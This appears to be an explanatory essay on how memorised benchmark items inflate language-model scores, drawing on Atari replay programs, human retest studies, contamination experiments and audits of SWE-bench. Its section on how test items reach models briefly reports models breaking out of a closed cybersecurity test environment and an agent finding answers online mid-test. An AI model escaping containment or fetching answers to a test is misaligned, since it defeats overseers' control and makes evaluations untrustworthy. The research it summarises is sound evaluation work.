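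Unlike Block's machine, this program stored rules instead of answers, so it could continue a number sequence that nobody had written before. But Sanghi had noticed the patterns and written them into the program, and Sanghi and Dowe expected it to fail any test that used unfamiliar types of question. Like the engineer's game-playing program, it would score zero on Chollet's formula.

*IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernandez-Orallo, 2012) reports that in 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman offered to have the editorial board of the journal *Intelligence* create a unique set of tests for any computer whose makers wanted a real IQ score. He doubted that anyone would accept soon. The paper points out that a program had already achieved an average score in 2003. That program depended on knowing the types of question in advance, so Detterman's offer was harder to meet. Language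 models have since overtaken the program, which now matters mainly because it got average test scores while being able to do almost nothing else.

### Replaying Atari games

Machines have also earned high scores by storing whole sequences of actions. Researchers began using the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of games for the Atari 2600 console, to see whether one program could learn many different games. The original games had no randomness, so each one started in the same state and the same actions always led to the same result. A program could therefore find a good sequence of moves by trial and error and repeat it while ignoring the screen.

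*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2017) tested a program called the Brute that played Atari games largely from memory. It recorded every sequence of moves it had tried and the score each had earned, followed the best one so far, and occasionally made a random move in case that scored higher. In an earlier comparison, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

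Machado and colleagues then introduced "sticky actions". At each step there was a 25% chance that the game would ignore the program's new choice and repeat its previous action. A player who reacts to the screen can correct for this. A stored sequence soon goes wrong, because a plan with twenty changes of action has only about a 0.3% chance of running exactly as intended. They compared the Brute with DQN, a neural network that learns to choose actions from the screen images. Each program trained from scratch, with and without sticky actions, for 50 million frames. These are the average scores from the last hundred games:

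| Game | Brute, original | Brute, sticky | DQN, original | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the original version, the Brute scored about twice as high as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, the Brute's score fell by 96% on Asterix and 90% on Space Invaders, while DQN's scores hardly changed.

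A change to a test has this effect only if it alters something the stored answer depends on. Other researchers had tried starting each game from a randomly chosen point, but Machado and colleagues note that programs like the Brute still do well under that rule, because everything after the start remains predictable.

The Brute's approach was sensible in the original games because the same moves always produced the same result. Similarly, in an earlier experiment with another program, HyperNEAT, a version that memorised did better when the games had no randomness, while a version trained with some random disturbance did better when they did. This fits Wang's view that a fixed procedure is more efficient in a stable environment. The original scores did not show whether a program was responding to the game or replaying memorised moves.

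### Practice and coaching in people

People can also prepare for the particular test they are about to take. Hausknecht, Trevor and Farr (2002), in *Retaking Ability Tests in a Selection Setting*, followed 4,726 candidates for law enforcement jobs who could retake identical tests. Scores on the cognitive test rose significantly between the first and second attempts, and again between the second and third.

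*Retesting in selection* (2007) pooled 50 studies with 134,436 participants and found an average gain of 0.26 standard deviations when people retook a test, or about four points on an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15. The gain was larger when people had coaching or took exactly the same test again. *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) pooled 174 samples and found that scores stopped rising after the third test.

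Pallentin, Rummel and Danner (2026), in *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, tested 203 people three times and found that they gained about ten IQ points at each retest. Two retests would raise an average score to one that only about 8% of people normally reach. The gain was largest on memory tasks and smallest on creativity tasks.

If these gains reflected greater intelligence, people should also do better outside the test. *Retest Effects in Operational Selection Settings* (2005) compared people who passed admissions tests on their first attempt with people who got the same score on their second. Those who passed the first time did better in their studies. For the knowledge test, however, the second score predicted academic performance better than the first, probably because candidates had learned the subject between attempts and could use that knowledge in their courses.

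te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier (2007), in *Score gains on g-loaded tests*, analysed 64 test-retest studies and concluded that the gains are not gains in g, the general factor behind the correlations between tests. The more a test depended on g, the less people's scores rose.

Gains from practice can correlate negatively with tests' dependence on g even when practice raises g. Suppose practice raises g by 0.1 standard deviations, and three tests depend on g with strengths of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The rise in g adds 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04 to their scores. If people also learn tricks specific to each test worth 0.05, 0.20 and 0.35, the total gains are 0.13, 0.26 and 0.39, and their correlation with the tests' dependence on g is a perfect −1. The negative correlation therefore shows that test-specific learning accounts for most of the gain, but not that it accounts for all of it.

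Researchers often try to separate gains in intelligence from the effects of practice by comparing people who receive training with people who only take the test twice. But Hayes and colleagues, quoted in the online post *What does it take to show intelligence gains?*, argue that even a larger gain in the trained group need not be a gain in fluid intelligence, because the training may have taught a better strategy for that kind of question.

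Retesting also raises a difficulty for the adaptation view, because someone who does better the second time has learned from experience. If intelligence were learning from experience, one might expect abler people to gain more. Pallentin and colleagues found that overall gains did not differ significantly between people and had no relation to their initial ability. With 203 participants, the study could have missed a modest difference, and getting used to a test may be too easy to reveal differences between people.

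Practice became a political question in Britain in the 1950s because of the eleven-plus, the exam that decided which children went to academically selective grammar schools. It usually included an intelligence test, which supporters had valued as a measure of ability that schooling and money could not easily change. Psychologists such as Philip Vernon argued that practice and coaching did raise scores. If a district had grammar places for the top fifth of children, the pass mark would be about 113, so a child who scored 110 would fail but would pass with an ordinary retest gain of four points. One remedy was to give every child some practice, so that those with private tutors had less of an advantage. This works when everyone starts from roughly the same place and a few hours of practice produce most of the possible gain. It is much harder to do with language models, whose makers may have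 trained them on very different amounts of test material.

### Knowledge as part of intelligence

Defenders of the performance definition can reply that much of what we call intelligence is stored knowledge. A child who has memorised that seven eights are fifty-six can work out 17 × 8 by adding 80 and 56. Memory supplies part of the answer, but the child still has to see how to use it. Schools teach multiplication tables, vocabulary and the dates of wars for much the same reason, and nobody thinks learning them makes children less intelligent.

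Results from human testing support this reply. Vocabulary tests are about the clearest case of stored answers in an IQ test, since a person either knows what "ledger" means or does not. Yet according to *More than just 1 g*, they are consistently among the tests that depend most on g, and tests that draw more on a particular culture's knowledge tend to depend more on g. Kan, Wicherts and colleagues (2013), in *On the Nature and Nurture of Intelligence and Specific Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 23 twin studies with 7,852 people. Among adults, score differences on the culture-dependent tests tended to be more closely associated with genetic differences than those on the other tests.

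One explanation is that people learn most words by inferring their meaning from context, so a large vocabulary reflects years of successful learning. If so, a vocabulary test would stop working for someone who memorised its word list the night before, because they would get the same score without those years of learning. In adults who have not prepared, stored knowledge is good evidence of intelligence because of how they usually acquire it.

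The child can combine stored facts to answer a question whose answer nobody supplied, while Block's machine only retrieves complete replies. A tester can usually tell the two apart by asking for combinations that a system is unlikely to have stored. This would not work on a system that had stored every combination, but such a system is impossible.

### What each side has to concede

Someone who defines intelligence by performance can dismiss Block's machine as impossible, but the Brute was real and so are coached candidates. To explain why their scores mislead, the definition has to count only performance that extends to cases the taker has not prepared for. Gignac and Szodorai already do this by requiring novel tasks. Boring's claim that intelligence is what the tests test is compatible with that change only if the tests also check what the taker already knew.

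Even if intelligence is defined as adaptation, improving behaviour doesn't prove that something is intelligent, since Block's machine would appear to learn the card game. That definition also doesn't make recall the opposite of intelligence. A doctor who recognises measles at a glance has worked nothing out, but patients would not prefer one who had to reason it out. If the next patient has a rash that fits no disease the doctor knows, the doctor will have to adapt, and will do it far better because of what they memorised at medical school.

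## How memorised test items raise a score

A language model can memorise a benchmark without anyone intending it, whereas the Brute was built to store moves and coached candidates know they were coached. The effect on the model's score depends on how many questions it can answer only because it has memorised the answers.

### How the items reach a model

Test items enter training data most directly through web pages that contain the questions and answers. Researchers post benchmarks on public sites so that others can use them, and forums and exam-preparation sites repost the questions. Before training, developers usually search their text for passages that match a benchmark. GPT-3's developers, for example, looked for 13-word sequences that appeared in both.

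That search misses questions that someone has reworded or translated. It also misses much of what people write about a question, such as a forum post that explains why option C is correct without repeating the wording. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* that fragments of solutions, and text that other models generated from the originals, can also survive the cleaning.

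Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much the usual filters miss. They searched the training text of Olmo 3, an openly documented model, for passages that pose the same problem as a benchmark item in different words, then ran published and standard filters on those passages. Together, the filters removed 11% of the passages that matched items in CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems, and 0.6% of those that matched items in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

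Keeping a benchmark private prevents all of these leaks, because nobody can copy, reword or discuss questions they have not seen. But Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, identify other ways that training text can help a model on a private test. The writers of a private test on genetic diagnosis may take their questions from published case reports, so a model that has read the reports can recall the diagnoses. Another question may ask which gene causes a disease, giving only the evidence available before the gene was discovered, although the model's training text includes the discovery. New questions may also follow a pattern so common in the training text that the model can answer them without the intended reasoning.

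Test items can also enter during post-training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two versions of one model, one trained on about 15,000 clean examples and the other on 13,735 examples that included three copies of each of six benchmarks. The clean version averaged 42.5% on those benchmarks and the contaminated one 53.3%. A third version, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%, so training on far more clean data raised the score more than including the test items in a small dataset did.

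The same thing can happen in reinforcement learning. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) simulates this by mixing half the questions from two AIME competitions into a collection of about 46,000 practice problems.

A system that can search the web may find the answers during the test itself. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a research agent on six medical benchmarks and recorded every page it opened. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found the answer online for nearly a quarter of the questions. Its current answer was right 19% of the time when it opened such a page, and 79% of the time one step later.

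Answers can also be inside the test environment. A programming test may ask for a bug fix that is already in the project's version history. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their closed environment, although accounts differ on whether they reached an answer key. Angulo and colleagues conclude that a benchmark's makers cannot certify it as free of this kind of leak, because whether a leak occurs depends on what a particular model does in a particular run.

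### Contamination and training towards a benchmark

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's own items, answers or hidden tests are in the training data. Benchmark-targeted training uses material made to resemble the benchmark, without its actual test items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls the first "benchleaking" and the second "benchmaxxing". The first is like a teacher obtaining next week's exam paper and going through it in class, while the second is like a teacher setting a hundred similar problems, which may help the class do better than its general ability would suggest.

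For borderline cases, Angulo and colleagues suggest asking whether keeping the benchmark secret would have prevented the exposure. Secrecy would have prevented a paraphrase or translation of a test question, so these count as direct leaks. It would not have prevented someone from writing new problems in a familiar style.

Training can target a benchmark as early as pretraining, through the choice of text. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers chose text to match one of ten benchmarks at a time. Each choice gave the best score, or tied for best, on the benchmark it matched. Text chosen for WinoGrande, a language-understanding test, also raised scores on another test of that kind but lowered them on tests of knowledge. Text chosen to match all ten benchmarks at once avoided this trade-off.

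The effects of contamination and targeted training can be hard to tell apart. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries, along with worked answers from a stronger model. Its score on the other half rose from 66% to 87%, and it scored 88% on the half it had trained on. Training on new stories with the same underlying logic worked about as well.

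The model's score on a related benchmark of detective stories stayed flat at about 28%. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, because the model improved on unseen questions from the same benchmark but not on similar questions elsewhere. The evidence that the improvement doesn't carry over is weak, since guessing would score about 24% on the detective stories, which may have been too hard to show any gain. Training on reworded MBPP exercises did raise the score on a different programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%.

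The researchers also tried a more realistic proportion of test questions, mixing four reworded versions of each of 125 MuSR questions into 10,000 ordinary training examples. Three models trained on this mixture scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 questions than the same models trained on clean examples. For Olmo, part of the gap arose because the version trained on clean examples got worse during training.

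Questions that a system has never seen can therefore expose stored answers and still overstate its ability to reason about anything else.

### A simple model of the score

Suppose a system can work out the answers to a share a of a benchmark's items, and has stored the answers to a share m. Suppose also that it is no more likely to have stored an answer it could work out than one it could not. It then fails only on items that it can neither solve nor recall, so

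score = a + m(1 − a)

A system that can solve 70% of a test's items and has memorised none of the answers (a = 0.7, m = 0) scores 0.70. A weaker system that can solve 50% and has memorised the answers to 60% (a = 0.5, m = 0.6) scores 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.80, so it ranks first. On a hundred items, about thirty of the weaker system's sixty memorised answers are for items it could have solved anyway, and the other thirty raise its score from 50 to 80.

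The gain from stored answers is m(1 − a), so for the same m a weaker system gains more. If both systems had stored 60% of the answers, the stronger would gain 18 points and the weaker 30, giving scores of 0.88 and 0.80. The order would be right again, but the gap would shrink from 20 points to 8, and on a hundred items chance alone could easily produce a gap of 8. The comparison is therefore unfair even when both systems have memorised the same share of the answers, because it hides real differences.

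Strong systems gain little from access to the answers because they have few wrong answers left to correct. Wang and colleagues found that Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical benchmark. It scored 97% without web search, which left at most three points to gain, and 99% with it.

If m is known, anyone can rearrange the formula to find a:

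a = (score − m) / (1 − m)

The score alone does not determine a. A score of 0.80 could come from a system with a = 0.8 and no stored answers, one with a = 0.5 and m = 0.6, or one that can solve nothing and has stored 80% of the answers. Outsiders seldom know m, because they can't see the training data. Even a copy of the data would not reveal m, because a model does not retain everything it is trained on.

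The assumption that stored answers are spread evenly is also doubtful. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), easy items are more likely than hard ones to appear word for word in training data, because specialists write the hard ones and fewer people repost them. A bias towards easy items could lower the score of the weaker system above from 0.80 to as little as 0.60, if its sixty stored answers included all fifty items it could work out. If they instead included all fifty it could not work out, it would score 1.00.

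This also makes it harder to correct a score afterwards. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, compared pairs of models trained identically, except that one of each pair had also seen some benchmark items. The clean model's score was taken as what the contaminated one should have scored. Dropping the leaked items gave roughly the right score if they were a random selection, but if they were the hard ones, it left an easier test and a score that was still too high.

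For each item, Wei and colleagues estimate the chance that the model memorised it and the chance that the model would have got it right without memorising it. Suppose a model answers an item correctly, has a 90% chance of having memorised the answer, and would otherwise have had a 50% chance of success. The item then counts as 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55 of a mark.

One proposal is that developers deliberately plant a few test items in the training data to estimate the chance of memorisation. They can then compare the model's behaviour on items they know it saw with its behaviour on items it did not see. About ten examples were enough to calibrate a simple detector. The detectors were nearly perfect at recognising items that had appeared 64 times or more, but barely better than chance for items that had appeared only once. The method also depends on the developer, since nobody else can put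 items into the training data.

Outsiders often compare a model's answers to published questions with its answers to reworded ones. This can fail too, because it detects only memory tied to the wording. *CleanScore* (2026) reports a model that had learned nearly a fifth of the leaked items but showed no advantage on the published wording.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its usual wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, call it the Goodhart–Campbell law, after Goodhart and the social scientist Donald Campbell. They think AI benchmarks are especially vulnerable to it because the people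 who evaluate models often stand to gain from the results.

*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) notes that in human testing the law covers practices such as coaching and teaching to the test. In AI, according to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), it covers training on test items, selective reporting, and tuning a model to the preferences of the people who rate it. If a developer trains ten versions of a model and publishes only the best result, the published score will probably be too high even if no version saw a test item, because the best result probably owes something to luck.

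The law applies only when people can raise a test score more easily than the ability behind it. If an arithmetic exam has new and varied questions every year, a school that wants better results has little choice but to teach arithmetic, which raises a in the formula for the score. If the same questions come back each year, the school can raise m instead, which is much easier.

Goodhart's law does not explain every inflated score. A developer who accidentally collects a web page of test answers has not targeted the test, but the score rises anyway. The law may still explain why the developer is slow to look for the problem.

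The harm done by targeting a measure depends on the measure's errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results for a measure that equals the true goal plus an error. Choosing the highest scorers still works if extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become more common, selection becomes useless and can even do harm. For example, an employer who hires the top scorer on a test will usually get someone able if the only errors come from tiredness and lucky guesses, but will probably get a weak candidate if a few weak candidates have stolen the answer key.

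### Planting a mathematics test in the training data

Researchers can measure how contamination changes a score by adding a known number of copies of a test to the training data and comparing the model's score with that of a model trained without them. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, did this with MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. They trained a separate model for each combination of model size, from 34 million to 344 million weights, and number of copies, from 0 to 3,162.

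With ten or fewer copies of the test set in the training text, scores stayed near those of clean models, but at about a hundred copies they jumped almost to the maximum. The test set is about 1.4 million tokens long, so a hundred copies would be a large amount, about 2% of the largest model's training text and 20% of the smallest's.

Schaeffer and colleagues then changed the problems. One version reworded each problem and kept the numbers, and another kept the wording and changed the numbers. The score of every contaminated model they tested fell to the level of the clean models, which was almost exactly zero. The contaminated models had learned no mathematics from the copies. In the formula, a was about 0, so the score was about m.

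The copies affected the models' probabilities well before they affected the marks. Researchers measure this with the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each correct token, so a lower loss is better. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the lowest loss on the test that a model trained without copies of it could reach with unlimited computing. Almost every model that had seen even one copy had a lower loss than that. The estimated lowest loss was 3.59 with no copies and 0.03 with 316, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 3% and 97% for each correct token.

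Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. A larger model retains more of what it reads, so its m is higher. This is consistent with the formula, in which weaker systems gain more than stronger ones with the same m.

The effect also depended on later training. When training continued on up to sixteen times as much text, all of it new, heavily contaminated models got worse on the test because the new text diluted the copies, while clean models improved. Schaeffer and colleagues also trained models on MATH's separate set of practice problems. This raised the scores of models trained on fewer than ten copies of the test and lowered the scores of those trained on more. The practice problems seem to have taught the models some mathematics but made them forget memorised solutions, which had been worth more marks. A drop in score after extra practice can therefore be a sign of earlier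 contamination.

Scores also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token. Scores held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56, but at 1 they fell by about half for lightly contaminated models and by a factor of up to 40 for heavily contaminated ones.

Accuracy fell most on long solutions. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the accuracy of the largest model, with 316 copies, by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400. We would expect this if the model were reciting. If a model has a 99% chance of recalling each token, it has a 37% chance of reciting 100 tokens correctly and a 2% chance of reciting 400. Someone who understands the problem can choose a different word and still solve it.

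But recitation can also get easier as it goes along, because each line is a reminder of the next. For most of the models, the loss at the t-th token of a solution followed the formula

loss at token t = E + A × t^(−α)

where E is the part that never goes away and α sets how fast the rest shrinks. The chance of reciting the whole solution depends on the sum of these losses. If E is above zero, the chance falls exponentially with length. If E is about zero and α is at most 1, it falls more slowly but still heads towards zero. If E is about zero and α is more than 1, the sum has a limit, so a model can recite a solution of any length with some fixed chance. With A = 1 and α = 2, for example, the chance never drops below about 19%. Schaeffer and colleagues found this last pattern in heavily contaminated models. A higher temperature lowers the effective α, which can push a model back into forgetting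 its lines.

Raising the temperature is therefore a useful but unreliable check. Clean models also did worse at high temperatures, and thorough enough memorisation may survive them. The thresholds may not apply to current systems. The largest model was tiny by today's standards, and no model could solve the problems without help, so the experiment could not show how stored answers combine with real ability.

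### Tasks with answers that nobody could work out

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, isolated the effect of exposure by writing tasks that skill alone could not solve. Each task described a short program with one value missing. For example, a Python program might have to select records with a value of at least 3, 5, 7 or 9, depending on a private rule. The model saw the four options and a code that identified the rule, but nothing in the task showed which option the rule required. Singh checked that exactly one option in each task made the program pass all its hidden tests.

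Singh used 2,048 groups of tasks, called families, half in Python and half in SQL, a language for querying databases. Singh gave each of two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, two adapters per language. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained without changing the original model. One adapter learned the answers to half the families, and the other learned the rest. Each answer appeared 32 times in each of two formats.

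This comparison is fair because every family has a result from an adapter that saw its answer and one from an adapter that did not. The questions are the same and both adapters had the same amount of training, so the difference can't come from easier questions or from more training overall.

Singh tested each family in its original form, reworded, and with a changed schema, meaning new names for the data fields. Singh also tested the unmodified models. With sixteen answers to each question, there were 589,824 answers in total. The table shows accuracy on the original questions and the gains from exposure, in percentage points, for all three forms.

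| Model and language | Not exposed | Exposed | Gain, original | Gain, reworded | Gain, new schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

All twelve gains were too large to attribute to chance differences between families. Rewording the questions made almost no difference, and gains of 2.80 to 5.60 points remained after the change of schema.

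This looks like the opposite of what Schaeffer and colleagues found, since their models lost their entire gain when the wording changed. One likely reason is that each rule's identifying code stayed the same in all three forms of Singh's questions. A model that had linked the code to the right option could ignore the rest, much as a student might recognise a reworded question by its number. A reworded mathematics problem has no such label. The experiments also differed in the kind of training and in what the models had to recall, which was a full solution in Schaeffer's and a single option in Singh's.

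The models that had not seen the answers scored about 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, so a in the formula is 0.25. The gains then imply that the adapters recalled about 4% to 14% of the answers they had seen. Those figures depend partly on Singh's settings. For instance, Gemma answered the SQL questions at a temperature of 1.8, which makes its choices very random.

The gains don't show how much contamination inflates scores on real benchmarks. A model can answer some real benchmark questions unaided, so leaking those answers would add nothing. Real benchmark items may also appear in the training data once or thousands of times, whereas Singh fixed the number of repetitions. Singh trained only one adapter for each half of the answers in each combination of model and language, so the experiment doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

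## What audits have found in AI benchmarks

In the experiments with planted answers, the researchers knew what each model had seen. Auditors of published models usually have to infer this from the model's behaviour. They also have to check the test itself, since a flawed test can lower a score, just as a leaked answer can raise one.

### Looking for signs of a leak

The simplest sign of contamination is an unusually low loss on the test items, meaning that the model gives their exact wording a high probability. But predictable wording also gets a low loss. Any model trained on a lot of school arithmetic will give a high probability to the end of "Tom had 12 apples and gave away 5. How many did he have left?" Schaeffer and colleagues could rule out this explanation because they had trained a clean version of each contaminated model. Outsiders have no clean version, so a low loss is a reason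 to investigate but proves little by itself.

A second method is to give the model the beginning of a test item and see whether it can write the rest. *Time Travel in LLMs* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) did this with two prompts, one that named the dataset and told the model to complete the item exactly, and one that asked for a completion without naming the dataset. One item came from WNLI, a set of sentence pairs that test what a pronoun refers to. In its first part, a dog chases a cat up a tree, and "It waited at the top." When the prompt named the dataset, OpenAI's GPT-4 added "The cat waited at the top," exactly as in WNLI. Without the name, it wrote a longer sentence of its own.

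Golchin and Surdeanu sampled ten items from each part of a dataset and counted that part as leaked if the model reproduced one item exactly or two almost exactly. Across 28 combinations of model and data, the results matched human experts' judgments 92% to 100% of the time. But the experts were judging the same kind of evidence and had no access to the training records. In a better check, Golchin and Surdeanu trained GPT-3.5 on items that the method had classified as clean, and the method then detected them.

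Golchin and Surdeanu argue that only contamination can explain why a model does better when the prompt includes the dataset's name, but the name also indicates what the dataset's items look like. The second sentence in a WNLI pair often just replaces the pronoun with a noun, so a model familiar with the format could have written "The cat waited at the top" without having seen that item. Familiarity with the format is a much weaker explanation when a model reproduces a long passage exactly.

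A third method is to write new questions that match the old ones and see whether scores fall. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Annotators looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that took the same number of steps, without help from any language model. A second person solved each new problem, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. The team kept 1,205 problems, chosen so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, and called the set GSM1k.

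Scores could fall because the new questions are harder, so Zhang and colleagues checked for this in three ways. They showed people four GSM8K problems and one new one, and people picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Other annotators solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 GSM8K problems in fifteen minutes. Two models released before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both sets.

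Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems compared with GSM8K. Several families, including Microsoft's Phi and most of the Mistral models, did worse on the new problems at almost every size. On tests this long, a model that gets 70% right could easily show a gap of three or four points by chance, so a pattern across a whole family is better evidence than one model's result. Models with a lower loss on GSM8K tended to show larger gaps, with a rank correlation of about 0.6.

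The leading models of 2024 showed almost no gap. Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a gap, and Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that Mistral had kept GSM8K out of the training data of that model alone. They concluded that the strongest models had probably learned enough arithmetic to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. The formula for the score predicts this, because stored answers add little when a system can already work out most of them. The weaker Phi-2, whose accuracy fell by 6%, still solved over half the new problems.

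A lower score on a replica shows that the original score was too high, but not whether the model trained on the test items or on similar material. The MuSR experiment showed that a close replica can also fail to detect targeted training. For multiple-choice tests, *Training on the benchmark is not all you need* proposes an easier check for leaks: shuffling the answer options, which leaves the meaning of the question unchanged.

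The strongest evidence that test items were in a model's training data is the model writing out a complete item when no part of it was in the prompt. A long question with its options and answer is very unlikely to appear by chance. But a model may have memorised items without producing them in a particular probe, so finding none does not prove that the training data contained no test items.

### Correct fixes that failed SWE-bench Verified

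SWE-bench, published in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real bugs from twelve open-source Python projects. For each bug, the model gets a description and the project's code from before the repair, but not the tests used to check its fix. Some of these tests fail on the original code and should pass after a correct repair, and the rest check that nothing else has broken.

OpenAI found that some of SWE-bench's tests rejected correct repairs, so it had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems. In August 2024 it published 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of progress in coding.

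Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, estimated that between 5% and 10% of the benchmark's problems were still faulty. They found 85 problems that none of the five best systems on the leaderboard had solved, inspected 40 of them, and judged 14 invalid. Their estimate assumes a similar rate among the other problems that few or no systems had solved. They judged strictly to get an upper limit.

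That limit was too low. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). The rate for the whole benchmark is probably much lower, since OpenAI chose problems that its model had trouble with. But those 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and the audit did not cover the other 362.

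In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One problem was to change a tool that draws diagrams of code. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description didn't name, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One bug report described a missing solution in a mathematical function, but the original programmers had fixed three bugs together and their tests covered all three. Models often fixed the bug in the description but failed because of the other two.

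The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. A system that solved every sound problem and failed all 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%, so there was little room left for honest improvement.

The tests also accepted bad repairs. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* describes a study by the research organisation METR, in which four developers who maintain three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written repairs. They would have rejected about half of those that had passed the tests. Some rejections were for poor style, which SWE-bench does not try to measure, but many were for repairs that had not fixed the bug. The developers also approved only 68% of the human repairs that their projects had accepted. After adjusting for this, METR still found approval rates about 24 percentage points below the SWE-bench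 scores.

### When a faulty test rewards memory

Flawed tests and contamination are separate problems, since a test can reject correct repairs even if no model has seen it, and a sound test can still leak. But when a test checks for something that the description leaves out, a system that remembers the original repair has an advantage over one that can only work from the description.

OpenAI noticed signs of memorisation when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible. One concerned Django, a popular framework for building websites. Its tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not explicitly ask for, so a programmer who solved the problem with a different parameter name would fail. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter's name, a guess that it was added around Django 4.1 or 4.2, and a note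 that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Even an excellent programmer has little chance of solving such a problem without knowing the answer, so a pass is mostly a sign of memory.

GPT-5.2 could have learned this without seeing SWE-bench, because Django's code and release notes are public. OpenAI thought the model had information from the release notes. Angulo and colleagues suggest judging borderline cases by whether keeping the benchmark secret would have prevented the exposure, and here it would not have. The score is misleading either way, because most bugs that programmers want fixed don't have a published solution.

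OpenAI then tested whether its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview had memorised repairs. For each problem, GPT-5 had the description, the original repair and the tests, and spent up to fifteen turns trying to get each model to recall them. All three models could reproduce the original repair or specific wording from the description for some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, given only a problem's identification number, produced the new rule for valid usernames and the exact lines that had changed.

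A model that questions other models may give away answers it knows. OpenAI had a second model check for this, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. The examples show that all three models tested had seen some of the material, but OpenAI did not say how many of the 500 problems each could recall, so we can't tell how much memory added to their scores. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro.

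### SWE-bench Pro

In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had presented their test as resistant to contamination. It contained 1,865 problems from 41 projects, and many of the problems would take a professional hours or days. Scale AI, which built the test, says in its own *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) that it chose public projects with licences that make developers likely to leave them out of training data. It also partnered with start-ups whose code was private to buy access to problems.

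At launch, the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems was 23.3%, when top models were scoring over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5's score fell from 23.1% on the public problems to 14.9% on the private start-up code. Scale AI took this as a sign that unseen code gives a more realistic result. It may be right, but the private problems may also have been harder, because nobody had matched them to the public ones for difficulty, as Zhang and colleagues had matched GSM1k to GSM8k.

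Eight months later the best score was 80.3%. OpenAI audited the test and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 problems as suspicious. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken problems, or 27.4% of the public set. Five experienced engineers also reviewed each problem and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken.

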